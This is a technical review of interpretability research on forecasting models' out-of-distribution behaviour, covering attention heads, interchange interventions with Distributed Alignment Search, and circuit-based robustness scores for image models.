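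Each string finishes with an end marker, and Li and colleagues looked at how the attention heads distribute their weight from there. They call a head hierarchical if it consistently separates violations from other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contain both. There are two types:

- A violation-detecting head favors the violations.
- A sign-matching head favors the positions that have the same status as the last one. If the last parenthesis is a violation, it favors violations, and if not, it favors the other positions.

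In `())(((`, the last position is not a violation, so a violation-detecting head would favor the third position and a sign-matching head would favor the other five. In `())())`, the count runs 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 and the last position is a violation, so both heads would favor the third, fifth and sixth positions.

The definition uses only ID strings. Counting totals doesn't require locating the violations, so a head that tracks them suggests that the model has learned something about nesting. Whether the head produces the NESTED answers is a separate question, and the answer for sign-matching heads is surprising.

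Hierarchical heads never appeared in a model's first layer, so no one-layer model had any. Among the 180 deeper models, Li and colleagues forecast NESTED for each model with at least one such head and counted the forecast as right if the model's OOD accuracy was above 50%. The precision was 0.96 and the recall was 0.68, so models with a hierarchical head almost always leaned toward NESTED, but about a third of the models that leaned that way had no such head. Some of these may check nesting without one, since earlier theoretical work has shown that a transformer can do so with attention spread evenly over the string.

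The precision is partly due to the base rate, since few two-layer models leaned toward EQUAL-COUNT. The three-layer models are a harder test because their OOD behavior varied the most. Here too, models with a hierarchical head had higher OOD accuracy than those without one.

### A reversal on unseen training settings

Li and colleagues calculated these precision and recall figures on the models they had studied. For a fairer test, they fitted three predictors to 150 randomly chosen models, forecast which of the other 120 fell in the NESTED cluster, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The first predictor was the head rule. The second used 15 numbers that summarize a model's attention on 1,000 ID strings, such as the largest weight and the average position of the weight, without considering violations. The third was a baseline that ignored the model's internals and used only its depth,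 number of heads and weight decay.

In a second test, they held out all 30 models that shared one combination of depth and weight decay and fitted the predictors to the rest. They could score only the six of nine combinations that had produced both NESTED and other models. The table gives the AUROC.

| Forecast based on | Random split | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
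| Hierarchical-head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random splits, measurements of the models' internals predicted the rule less well than their training settings did. Nearly every held-out model had the same settings as others among the 150, and the settings largely determine the rule. For example, one-layer models never learned NESTED. Architecture can be even more informative. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, and all of them had an OOD accuracy above 60%.

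In the second test the order reverses, but the baseline's drop to 0.54 is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The 30 models in a held-out group all have the same depth and weight decay, so the baseline gives them nearly identical scores. Those scores differ only with the number of heads, which had no significant effect on OOD accuracy. A predictor that can't distinguish between the models has to get about 0.5. The test doesn't show whether training settings could predict how common NESTED would be in a new group, which they might do well.

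The second test does show that the attention patterns contain information that the settings lack. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data often shifted OOD accuracy by 10 points or more, and in the extreme case by over 90. Given one NESTED model and one other model from the same group, the head rule ranks them correctly about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 suggests that part of the rule's success in the random splits came from easy cases, such as telling one-layer models from deeper ones.

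A forecaster who has already trained and tested dozens of models with the same settings can rely on those results, but looking at attention is more useful when the combination of settings is new or there are several siblings to choose from. The forecaster can also use both, estimating from the settings how common a rule is likely to be and using the attention heads to help pick out the models that follow it.

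The attention statistics did slightly better than the head rule in both tests, although they don't use the idea of a violation. A forecast can therefore use a model's internals without anyone having interpreted them. The advantage of the head rule is that a person can understand what it is based on and look for the same thing in another task.

### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues looked for a similar head in models that turn English statements into questions. They took the task and training procedure from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). A typical training example is "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." To form the question, the model has to move "does" to the front. It could use a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause, since both rules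 pick "does" in this example.

The rules disagree about "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", because the first auxiliary belongs to the clause about singing. The hierarchical rule correctly gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Center-embedded sentences like this one, in which a clause interrupts the main clause, never appear in the training questions, only in the OOD test.

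Qin and colleagues found that the rest of the training data strongly affects which rule a model learns. Their models are trained to form questions and can also be trained to copy statements, which may be center-embedded. When the researchers left out all center-embedded sentences, none of the models from 50 random seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favored that rule. Every model was perfect on ID questions in both cases. Someone who knew what was in the training data could therefore have predicted well which rule the models would favor, without examining them.

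When the training data mixes sentence types, the random seed makes a large difference. Some runs settled on one rule, ending with an OOD accuracy of 0% or 100%. Others never settled, and their OOD accuracy kept swinging while their ID accuracy stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in OOD accuracy between consecutive checkpoints, saved 2,000 training steps apart. For an unstable run, the correct forecast of which rule the model will apply may depend on when training stops.

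Li and colleagues analyzed 79 models of this kind, each with six layers and about 19 million weights. The models differ essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings can't distinguish them. The researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that, just before the model writes the question, puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of ID sentences. They call this a Main Auxiliary-Detecting head, and 59 of the 79 models had at least one. Using the presence of such a head to predict hierarchical behavior on OOD sentences gave a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85.

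These figures look good until one works out the base rate. If 76% of the 59 flagged models were hierarchical, that is about 45 models. If those 45 are 85% of all the hierarchical models, there were about 53 in total, or 67% of the 79. The remaining numbers follow:

| | Hierarchical on OOD data | Not hierarchical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 | 20 |
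| Total | 53 | 26 | 79 |

Always guessing "hierarchical" would be right for 53 models (67%). Following the head rule would be right for 45 + 12, or 57 models (72%). Li and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.80 for the head rule, but always guessing "hierarchical" would also give 0.80.

The head helps predict which rule a model will apply, but only modestly better than general attention statistics do. By this reconstruction, 76% of the models with the head were hierarchical, compared with 40% of those without it. The two groups also had significantly different OOD accuracy, and this result generally held when the researchers changed both thresholds. In a cross-validated test, which scores each model with a predictor fitted to the others, predictions based on the head had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for those based on the general attention statistics.

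The head's name goes beyond the evidence, which may be one reason the forecast isn't better. In every ID sentence the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that locates the first auxiliary would pass the same test. A model that follows the linear rule has to find that word too. The neuron for male doctors that Lee and colleagues imagined is ambiguous in the same way. The parentheses task has less of this problem because ID strings with unequal totals contain violations, which a model can track or ignore.

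### How far the method reaches

Lee and colleagues say an interpretation should be falsifiable and reproducible, and should predict something new. They judge that attention patterns meet none of these standards. The parentheses results count against their judgment on prediction, since attention on ID strings did predict what held-out models would do on OOD strings. But the conditions were unusually favorable, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

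Both tasks are artificial, and the researchers knew the main candidate rules before they began, so they knew what kind of head to look for. In an ordinary application, nobody has a full list of the rules a model might have learned, and meaningful patterns are much harder to recognize without knowing which behavior they should go with. Some hierarchical heads also behave differently on OOD strings than on ID strings, so a description of a head based on ID strings may be wrong for OOD strings even when the forecast of the model's behavior is correct.

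The method also depends on having many models. Li and colleagues could tell that violation-tracking heads are associated with NESTED because they had hundreds of trained networks whose OOD answers they could check. For a large language model, there may be only a few comparable networks. Li and colleagues expect two further difficulties at that scale: a single attention head matters less in a larger network, and random variation between training runs has a smaller effect, though it doesn't disappear. If runs differ less, the training recipe would better predict which rule a model will apply, leaving less for attention patterns to explain.

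## Can a language model's internal variables show which unfamiliar inputs it will get wrong?

Li and colleagues compared hundreds of networks. A forecaster with only one large language model can compare inputs instead. Huang and colleagues study what happens inside a model on inputs it answers correctly, then check whether the same thing happens on a new input. If it doesn't, they predict that the model's answer is wrong. This method makes a separate answer forecast for each input.

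### Two checks on a price

The easiest of their tasks to follow is PriceTag. The prompt gives a price range, such as 4.00 to 9.00 dollars, and asks whether an item's price falls inside it. One algorithm for this task uses two causal variables:

- ABOVE is true if the price is higher than the lower bound.
- BELOW is true if the price is lower than the upper bound.

The answer is yes if both are true and no otherwise.

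Other algorithms would also work. For instance, a model could find the midpoint of the range and check whether the price is within half the range's width of it. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced the task and compared four possible algorithms for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. All four always give the right answer, so the researchers could not tell from Alpaca's answers alone which one it used. They had to change something inside the model and see what happened.

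### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies part of a model's internal state from one input, the source, into the model's run on another input, the base:

1. Run the model on the source and record its internal state at a chosen layer and position in the text.
2. Run the model on the base up to the same point, and replace part of its state with the corresponding part of the source's state.
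3. Let the run on the base continue, and read the answer.

Suppose the base has a range of 4 to 9 dollars and a price of 12. ABOVE is true and BELOW is false, so the answer is no. The source has a range of 2 to 10 dollars and a price of 6, so both variables are true. If the copied part contains BELOW, both variables are now true for the base, and the model should answer yes. If it contains ABOVE, the answer should stay no, because ABOVE was already true.

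The hard part is finding where the model keeps each variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why looking at single neurons can fail. Their example is a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

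The network answers True if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying $x_1$ from the source should change the answer to True. But copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still False. The network holds $x_1$ along the direction (0.94, 0.34) rather than in either neuron alone, because changing $x_1$ moves the state along that direction and changing $x_2$ moves it at a right angle. Copying the state's component along this direction gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which changes the answer to True.

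### Distributed Alignment Search

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), the method Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such directions by training. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the internal states for the base and the source, each a list of $d$ numbers. DAS learns a matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Together they span a subspace, and the intervention replaces only the part of the base's state inside it:

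$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + RR^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

Multiplying by $R^\top$ gives the difference between the two states along each of the $k$ directions, and multiplying by $R$ turns those differences back into a change to the full state. The part of the state at right angles to the subspace still comes from the base.

For each pair of inputs, the assumed algorithm determines the answer $y^*$ that the model should give after the swap. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ to make $-\log p(y^*)$ small, where $p(y^*)$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of inputs that the model had answered correctly. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their main model, interventions worked best at the whole-number part of the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for ABOVE and layers 11 and 12 for BELOW.

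The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that produce the answer the algorithm requires. For $N$ pairs, with $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer after swap $i$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y^*_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. In Alpaca, the highest IIA was 0.86 for the algorithm with both checks and 0.90 for a version with only ABOVE as a variable. The two other algorithms reached 0.70 and 0.72. With random directions, the scores were about 0.5 for the first two and 0.6 for the others.

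A high IIA does not prove that the model follows the algorithm. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high IIA supports the match only for the tested pairs, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA compares final outputs and ignores how the algorithm reaches them. DAS can also find meaningless directions. Wu and colleagues applied it to a network with random weights, which could not do the task, and got an IIA of up to 0.69. That fell to zero when they changed the prompts. Alpaca's directions held up much better. Those learned with a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 0.95 with a range of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars.

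### Predicting a wrong answer

Suppose Llama gets a PriceTag question with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. The range is 3.50 to 8.25 and the price is 8.90, so BELOW is false and the right answer is no, but the model answers yes. How could a forecaster tell from the model's internals that this answer is wrong?

Counterfactual simulation is one of the two methods that Huang and colleagues propose. If the model answered yes to the lira question by using the two checks, it must have treated BELOW as true. To test this, the forecaster takes 20 dollar questions that the model answered correctly, all with ABOVE true and BELOW false, such as one with a range of 2 to 6 and a price of 7. She copies the BELOW part of the lira question's state into each of these runs. If that part encodes "true", all 20 answers should switch from no to yes. If only 8 switch, the lira question scores 8/20, or 0.4.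 A second lira question, with a price of 5.00, might make 19 of the 20 switch and score 0.95. She would predict that the first answer is more likely to be wrong. She can test ABOVE in the same way.

In general, with $k$ correctly answered base inputs, the score is

$$s_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y^*_i].$$

This has the same form as IIA, except that $s_{\text{sim}}$ scores a single test input rather than a subspace over many pairs of inputs. When answers are hard to extract from free text, another version uses the probability of the first few words of the expected output.

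The method uses many bases because a model's answer may depend on things outside the algorithm. For example, the lira sign may have pushed the model toward yes. Copying only the BELOW part leaves the lira sign behind, and averaging over the bases evens out each one's peculiarities. The result is an estimate of how strongly the variable alone leads to the answer.

A "no" answer is harder to interpret because failing either check is enough to produce it. Huang and colleagues also observed that the model seems to skip the second check when the first one fails. If ABOVE is false, the model answers "no" whatever the value of BELOW.

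Value probing, the second method, needs no transplants. The forecaster trains a linear classifier on correctly answered inputs to tell the variable's possible values apart, using only the coordinates $R^\top h$ of the internal state $h$ in the subspace. For a new input, the score is the probability of the most likely value:

$$s_{\text{probe}} = \max_v\, p(v \mid R^\top h).$$

If the classifier gives BELOW a 0.58 probability of being true for the first lira question and 0.97 for the second, those probabilities are the scores, and the first answer again looks less reliable. Value probing adds almost no computation, while counterfactual simulation with 20 bases requires 20 more runs of the model for every variable tested.

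Both scores can miss a clear mistake. If the model misreads 8.90 as 3.90, it may represent BELOW as firmly true. All 20 transplants would then switch the answer to yes and the classifier would be nearly certain, even though the answer would be wrong.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, with two shifts per task. The percentages are the model's accuracy before and after each shift.

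| Task | What the model has to do | First shift | Second shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Say whether a price is in a range | Lira sign (96% → 91%) | Typos (96% → 80%) |
| IOI | Find the name that appears only once in a sentence | Names of Chinese poets (98% → 83%) | Reworded prompt (98% → 71%) |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Prompt in another language (90% → 86%) | Two examples from the same country (90% → 78%) |
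| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options called Alfa, Bravo and so on (65% → 60%) | Extra option stating that the answer is A (65% → 55%) |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passages (97% → 96%) | Reworded question (97% → 92%) |

Huang and colleagues define out-of-distribution (OOD) data relative to the task rather than the model's training text. They shift the data by changing details that shouldn't affect the algorithm, and they chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy.

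They compared their methods with two kinds of baseline, the model's confidence and a correctness probe. The probe is a linear classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. They used in-distribution (ID) data to train all methods and scored them by AUROC on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Balanced sets are convenient for comparing methods, but they make errors look easier to find than they are in use. If a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, 82% of the answers it flags in a balanced set will be wrong. With the lira sign, only 9% of the model's answers are wrong, so out of 1,000 answers the same detector would flag 63 wrong ones and about 137 right ones. Most of its flags would be false alarms, although its AUROC would be the same.

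### How well the forecasts worked

On in-distribution data, the causal methods had no general advantage. Counterfactual simulation was nearly perfect on IOI, with an AUROC of 0.999, but on PriceTag it scored 0.907, below the correctness probe's 0.955. On MMLU, no causal method beat confidence, which scored 0.810, compared with 0.798 for value probing and 0.785 for counterfactual simulation. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the only algorithm the researchers could assume for all of them concerns how a model picks an option from a list.

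The methods ranked differently under the shifts. With the lira sign, the correctness probe's AUROC on PriceTag fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only from 0.907 to 0.856, so choosing between them by ID performance would have meant choosing the worse one. Confidence scores had a similar problem because they depend on temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less even. Of two temperatures, the one that worked better on ID PriceTag questions had an AUROC of 0.804 on those questions but 0.498 with the lira sign, which is no better than guessing.

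Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC on 8 of the 10 shifts. These three show how much the results varied:

| Shift | Best confidence score | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| MMLU, new option names | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.765 | 0.777 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |

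On UnlearnHP, the version of confidence that did very well with longer passages fell to 0.491 with the reworded question. A forecaster couldn't have known in advance which shift it would work well on.

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. This figure is in percentage points. The method averaged 0.86 across the ten shifts, compared with 0.72 for the best single baseline. Picking the best baseline for each shift in hindsight raises the baseline average to 0.80 and reduces the advantage to about 6 points. That choice requires labeled OOD data, so 6 points understates the method's practical advantage. But at least one method that needed less compute often came fairly close.

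Part of the improvement came from reading the model's activations at the causal variable. Huang and colleagues also trained correctness probes on the subspaces that DAS had found. This made little difference for MMLU and UnlearnHP, where the causal variable is at the end of the prompt anyway. On the other six shifts, the average AUROC was 0.70 for the usual probe, 0.81 for the same kind of probe at the causal variable, and 0.90 for counterfactual simulation.

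Another experiment suggests that counterfactual simulation is most useful when the shift is large. In the RAVEL task, the prompt gave two cities from one country as examples, then asked about a city somewhere else. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUROC of 0.93. When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The AUROC of the best confidence score dropped to 0.74, but that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

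There is much less evidence for other models. On in-distribution RAVEL questions, counterfactual simulation clearly beat confidence in a 13-billion-weight Llama model (0.88 against 0.65) and slightly beat it in the base version of the 8-billion-weight model (0.89 against 0.87). The researchers didn't run it on a 70-billion-weight model because of the compute required.

### A test on computer code

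*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested both methods on two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged whether each one was correct by answering yes or no. The judgments were often wrong, with balanced accuracies between 57% and 74%, and the researchers tried to predict which ones were correct.

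In one test, the predictors were trained on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested on programs in another. In a second test, they were trained on either LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, or BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, and tested on the other. The table gives their AUROC.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, new language | Qwen3-Coder, contest to practical | Qwen3-Coder, practical to contest |
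|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.643 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Correctness probe | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.691 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
| Value probing | 0.728 | 0.646 | 0.485 | 0.695 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. No method transferred reliably between the two sets of problems. For Qwen3-Coder, all three trained predictors did slightly worse than guessing when trained on contest problems and tested on practical ones.

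Value probing usually did worse than counterfactual simulation in the original experiments, but it did equally well on Qwen3-Coder, so the transplants added nothing there. The benefit came from finding the right subspace. When Campos and colleagues replaced the learned subspace with random ones of the same size, the AUROC fell from 0.70–0.75 to 0.48–0.61.

Most of the causal methods' advantage came from recognizing problems on which the model was an unreliable judge. Among programs written for the same problem, all three trained methods had an AUROC of about 0.62 under language shift on Qwen3-Coder. The assumed algorithm may be partly responsible, because its only variable is the model's yes-or-no verdict. It doesn't describe how the model reaches that verdict, whereas PriceTag's algorithm includes the two checks behind the answer.

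The same researchers also tried to predict whether the program itself was correct, regardless of the model's verdict. On this task, the causal methods did no better than the best non-causal ones.

### Why control over the answer is not enough

Huang and colleagues found that, on ID data, subspaces with more control over the model's answers (higher IIA) tended to be better at predicting whether those answers were right (higher AUROC). This relation no longer held as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly.

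Their explanation is that the model computes some variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. In RAVEL, for example, a model must first register which city the question is about. Swapping in another city would change the answer, but registering the city's name doesn't show that the model knows which country the city is in. A variable can help predict errors only if it comes from a step where the model sometimes fails.

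The gap was wider in gpt-oss. In layers 17 to 21, Campos and colleagues found subspaces with an IIA of 0.91 to 0.95, so swapping them nearly always swapped the model's verdict. Under language shift, these subspaces had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58. Subspaces in two earlier layers had a lower IIA, 0.54 to 0.64, but predicted better, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.68. In Qwen3-Coder, subspaces with a high IIA predicted well, so the researchers couldn't use IIA alone to choose subspaces.

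Wu and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in Alpaca. On 1,000 PriceTag questions that the model got wrong, the IIA for the two checks was still 0.71, compared with 0.88 on questions it got right. Alpaca seemed to use much the same mechanism in both cases. This makes it harder to predict errors by looking for a different mechanism, though the lower IIA on wrong answers may still help.

An internal variable can also affect a model's output without affecting whether its answers are correct. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) examines a diffusion language model, which fills in its text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It reports an internal direction that tracked whether the model's answers to school mathematics problems were correct. Pushing the model's state along this direction changed how strongly the model endorsed its own answer but did not measurably change its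 accuracy. There is a separate dispute about whether a predictor needs to be causal at all.

### What the forecaster needs to know

Counterfactual simulation and value probing both start from a known algorithm, which Huang and colleagues took from earlier research on each task. Anyone who knows the PriceTag algorithm can compare the numbers and find the right answer, so the forecast is unnecessary in practice, though the task is a useful test of the method. RAVEL is closer to a real application. Its algorithm specifies only that the model looks up a country from a city, so a forecaster who doesn't know the country can still check whether the lookup seems to have worked.

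The forecaster also needs inputs that the model answers correctly, both to form training pairs for DAS and to serve as bases for the transplants. These inputs have to share a structure with the new input. The results on code suggest that even two sets of Python problems can be too different, and *Unsure but Certain* likewise found that its predictor needed refitting for each new task.

Finally, she needs the new input itself, as she would to forecast any answer. Counterfactual simulation normally also uses the model's answer to that input, so the warning comes after the model has responded. Value probing can give a warning slightly earlier, while the model is still processing the prompt. But before anyone had tried a lira sign, neither method could have predicted that it would lower PriceTag accuracy by 5 points.

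Such a forecast would have to describe the inputs on which the algorithm breaks down. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes a step toward this by sorting inputs according to whether swaps between them work as the assumed algorithm requires. The researchers trained a small language model to compute "($a$ and $b$) or $c$" and found a place inside it that seemed to hold the final answer, but with an IIA of only about 0.78. Sorting the inputs explained the low score. Swaps worked among inputs for which "$a$ and $b$" was false. The answer for those inputs is $c$, so a part of the model that tracks only $c$ looks as if it holds the final answer. A classifier could then predict which group a new input would fall into.

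The classifier can use facts about the input, such as whether $a$ and $b$ are true, so this kind of forecast doesn't always require running the model. But Li, Tan and colleagues excluded every input that the model got wrong, so their method predicts where an explanation of the model's right answers will hold. Nobody has yet shown that the same boundaries predict its errors.

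## Can circuits or representation geometry rank image models by robustness?

Huang and colleagues' methods compare inputs to a single model. Someone choosing among many trained models instead needs to rank them by how well they will perform on new data. In 2026, three groups tried to do this for image classifiers by examining their internals. Two compared circuits, and the third measured how a network arranges its representations of images. All three reported that their methods ranked models better than in-distribution (ID) accuracy did, but the size of the advantage depends a lot on which models they compared.

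### Deep and shallow connections

Peng and colleagues study vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them as a row of positions. They weight each connection in a circuit by how much the model's output changes when they ablate it. Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) compares the total weight of connections in the deep layers with that in the shallow layers. Suppose the deep and shallow totals are 6 and 2 in one model, and 4 and 4 in another. The ratios are 3 and 1, so DDB would rank the first model as more robust. DDB can help choose a model before deployment, once someone has collected unlabeled pictures from the target domain to measure it on.

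Circuit Shift Score (CSS) is for a model already in use. It is the distance between the model's circuit on familiar pictures and its circuit on new ones, and a larger distance is a warning that accuracy may have fallen. One of the simplest of the several distances Peng and colleagues define keeps only the strongest connections in each circuit and measures how little the two sets overlap. If each circuit keeps 100 connections and 60 are in both, there are 140 different connections in all, and the distance is 1 − 60/140, or 0.57.

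Interpreting that distance requires knowing how large it usually is when the model starts to fail. Peng and colleagues therefore calibrate the warning threshold on pictures altered with effects such as fog, noise or a cartoon style. So CSS needs familiar pictures, unlabeled new pictures and a calibration set.

Peng and colleagues report that DDB improved the correlation with out-of-distribution (OOD) performance by an average of 13.4% over existing measures, and that CSS improved it by 34.1%. These are gains in how closely a measure follows performance, not in the performance of the chosen models. If the 13.4% is a relative gain, it would raise a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85.

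The gain over ID accuracy alone can be much smaller. PACS contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. Training on one of these four domains and testing on another gives 12 combinations. Peng and colleagues publish results for each combination, and the table shows averages over all 12.

| Measure | Mean rank correlation with OOD accuracy | Mean $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.88 | 0.77 |
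| ATC (confidence) | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| DDB, best of three versions | 0.90 | 0.86 |

This version of DDB had a higher rank correlation than ID accuracy did in 10 of the 12 combinations, usually by a few hundredths. Its advantage in $R^2$ is larger because its values lie closer to a straight line, which helps estimate a model's accuracy but matters less for choosing the best model.

The high correlations are also partly due to the choice of models. The researchers started from six sets of weights. On PACS, models that started from random weights had an average OOD accuracy of 20%, and those from one kind of pretraining averaged 24%. Models from the other four kinds of pretraining averaged between 66% and 70%. If these two groups didn't overlap and each starting point supplied the same number of models, a measure that could only tell the groups apart would have a rank correlation of 0.82 with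 OOD accuracy. Choosing among the good models is harder. Those with the highest average ID accuracy (97%) had an average OOD accuracy of 68%, while those with an ID accuracy of 92% had a slightly higher OOD accuracy of 70%. A comparison within the good group would better test whether DDB adds anything.

It isn't obvious why depending on deep layers should go with robustness. *Layer by layer, module by module* reports that the deeper layers of pretrained vision transformers become less useful when new data differ from the pretraining data. This doesn't contradict the DDB result, because that study trained simple classifiers on each layer's output, whereas DDB measures which layers a model's own answers depend on. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found shortcut learning throughout the network, not just in the shallow layers, so we can't assume that a deep circuit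 avoids shortcuts.

ID accuracy can't serve as a baseline for CSS, because CSS ranks several shifts for a single model, and a model has only one ID accuracy. But the test shifts were less varied than their number suggests. On PACS, Peng and colleagues trained on sketches and made nine new domains by splitting the photos, cartoons and paintings into three random parts each, which amounts to about three different shifts. On ImageNet, 25 of the 27 new domains were blur, snow or frost at various strengths. Snow, frost and out-of-focus blur were also in the calibration set, so a threshold tuned on that set should work better on these domains than on an unexpected shift.

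*Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure. It calculates how much each internal channel of a network contributes to the score of the correct class, then measures how far this pattern has moved from the average for that class in training. The shift followed the loss of accuracy closely, with correlations mostly above 0.8. But the calculation uses the true label of every test picture, and anyone who has those labels can measure the accuracy directly, so the shift describes the loss of accuracy without forecasting it.

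### Building the Circuit Alignment Score

The Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) of Banerjee and colleagues needs no pictures from the target domain. It measures how much a model's circuits change between the domains it was trained on, on the assumption that a model whose circuits stay the same from photos to cartoons will also cope with sketches. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a pretrained network, freeze it and insert small trainable modules called adapters near its end. Train only the adapters and a final classifier.
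2. For each class in each training domain, set one adapter unit at a time to zero and record how much the score of the correct class changes. Keep the units with the largest effects, 30 per layer on PACS. In transformers, do the same for attention heads.
3. Set each kept unit to zero again and see how the kept units in the next layer respond. Draw a connection wherever the response exceeds a threshold. The result is a graph for, say, dogs in cartoons.
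4. Compare graphs from two domains with a graph kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two graphs from 0 to 1. The standard choice here counts the small branching patterns that both graphs contain.
5. Put the ratings in a matrix $S$, where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in the first domain and the circuit for class $j$ in the second.

The diagonal of this matrix compares each class with itself, and the other entries compare different classes. With $c$ classes, the score is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of everything else:

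$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}.$$

Suppose a model has only two classes, dogs and guitars, and its circuits for photos and cartoons give

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The photo and cartoon circuits have a similarity of 0.8 for dogs and 0.7 for guitars, so the mean similarity within a class is 0.75. The photo circuit for dogs has a similarity of 0.3 to the cartoon circuit for guitars, and the photo circuit for guitars has a similarity of 0.2 to the cartoon circuit for dogs, so the mean similarity between classes is 0.25. CAS is the difference between the two means, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

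CAS can fall in two ways. In the first, which Banerjee and colleagues call circuit drift, the model uses quite different circuits for cartoon dogs and cartoon guitars than for photographed ones. The diagonal might then fall to 0.5 and 0.4, and CAS would be 0.45 − 0.25, or 0.20. In the second, which they call entanglement, the circuits for dogs and guitars become hard to tell apart. If the diagonal stayed the same but both other entries rose to 0.6, CAS would be 0.75 − 0.60, or 0.15. For a model with three training domains, the score is the average over the three pairs of domains.

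The steps above require labeled pictures from every training domain and some extra training, although Banerjee and colleagues describe this as a forecast from weights alone.

### Forty-eight models

Banerjee and colleagues tested CAS on 48 models, which combined four architectures, four training methods and three settings meant to prevent overfitting. The training methods differ in how they treat the domains:

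- Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is plain training. It minimizes the average error over all the pictures and ignores which domain they come from.
- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) favors internal features for which the same final classifier works best in every domain.
- CORAL makes the features' means and correlations similar across domains.
- DANN trains the features so that a second network can't tell which domain a picture came from.

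Each model trained on all but one of a dataset's domains, and its OOD accuracy is its accuracy on the remaining domain. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and OOD accuracy on PACS and on two datasets with more categories, Office-Home (65 categories) and DomainNet (345 categories).

| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Source validation accuracy | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
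| Agreement-on-the-line | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ATC | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

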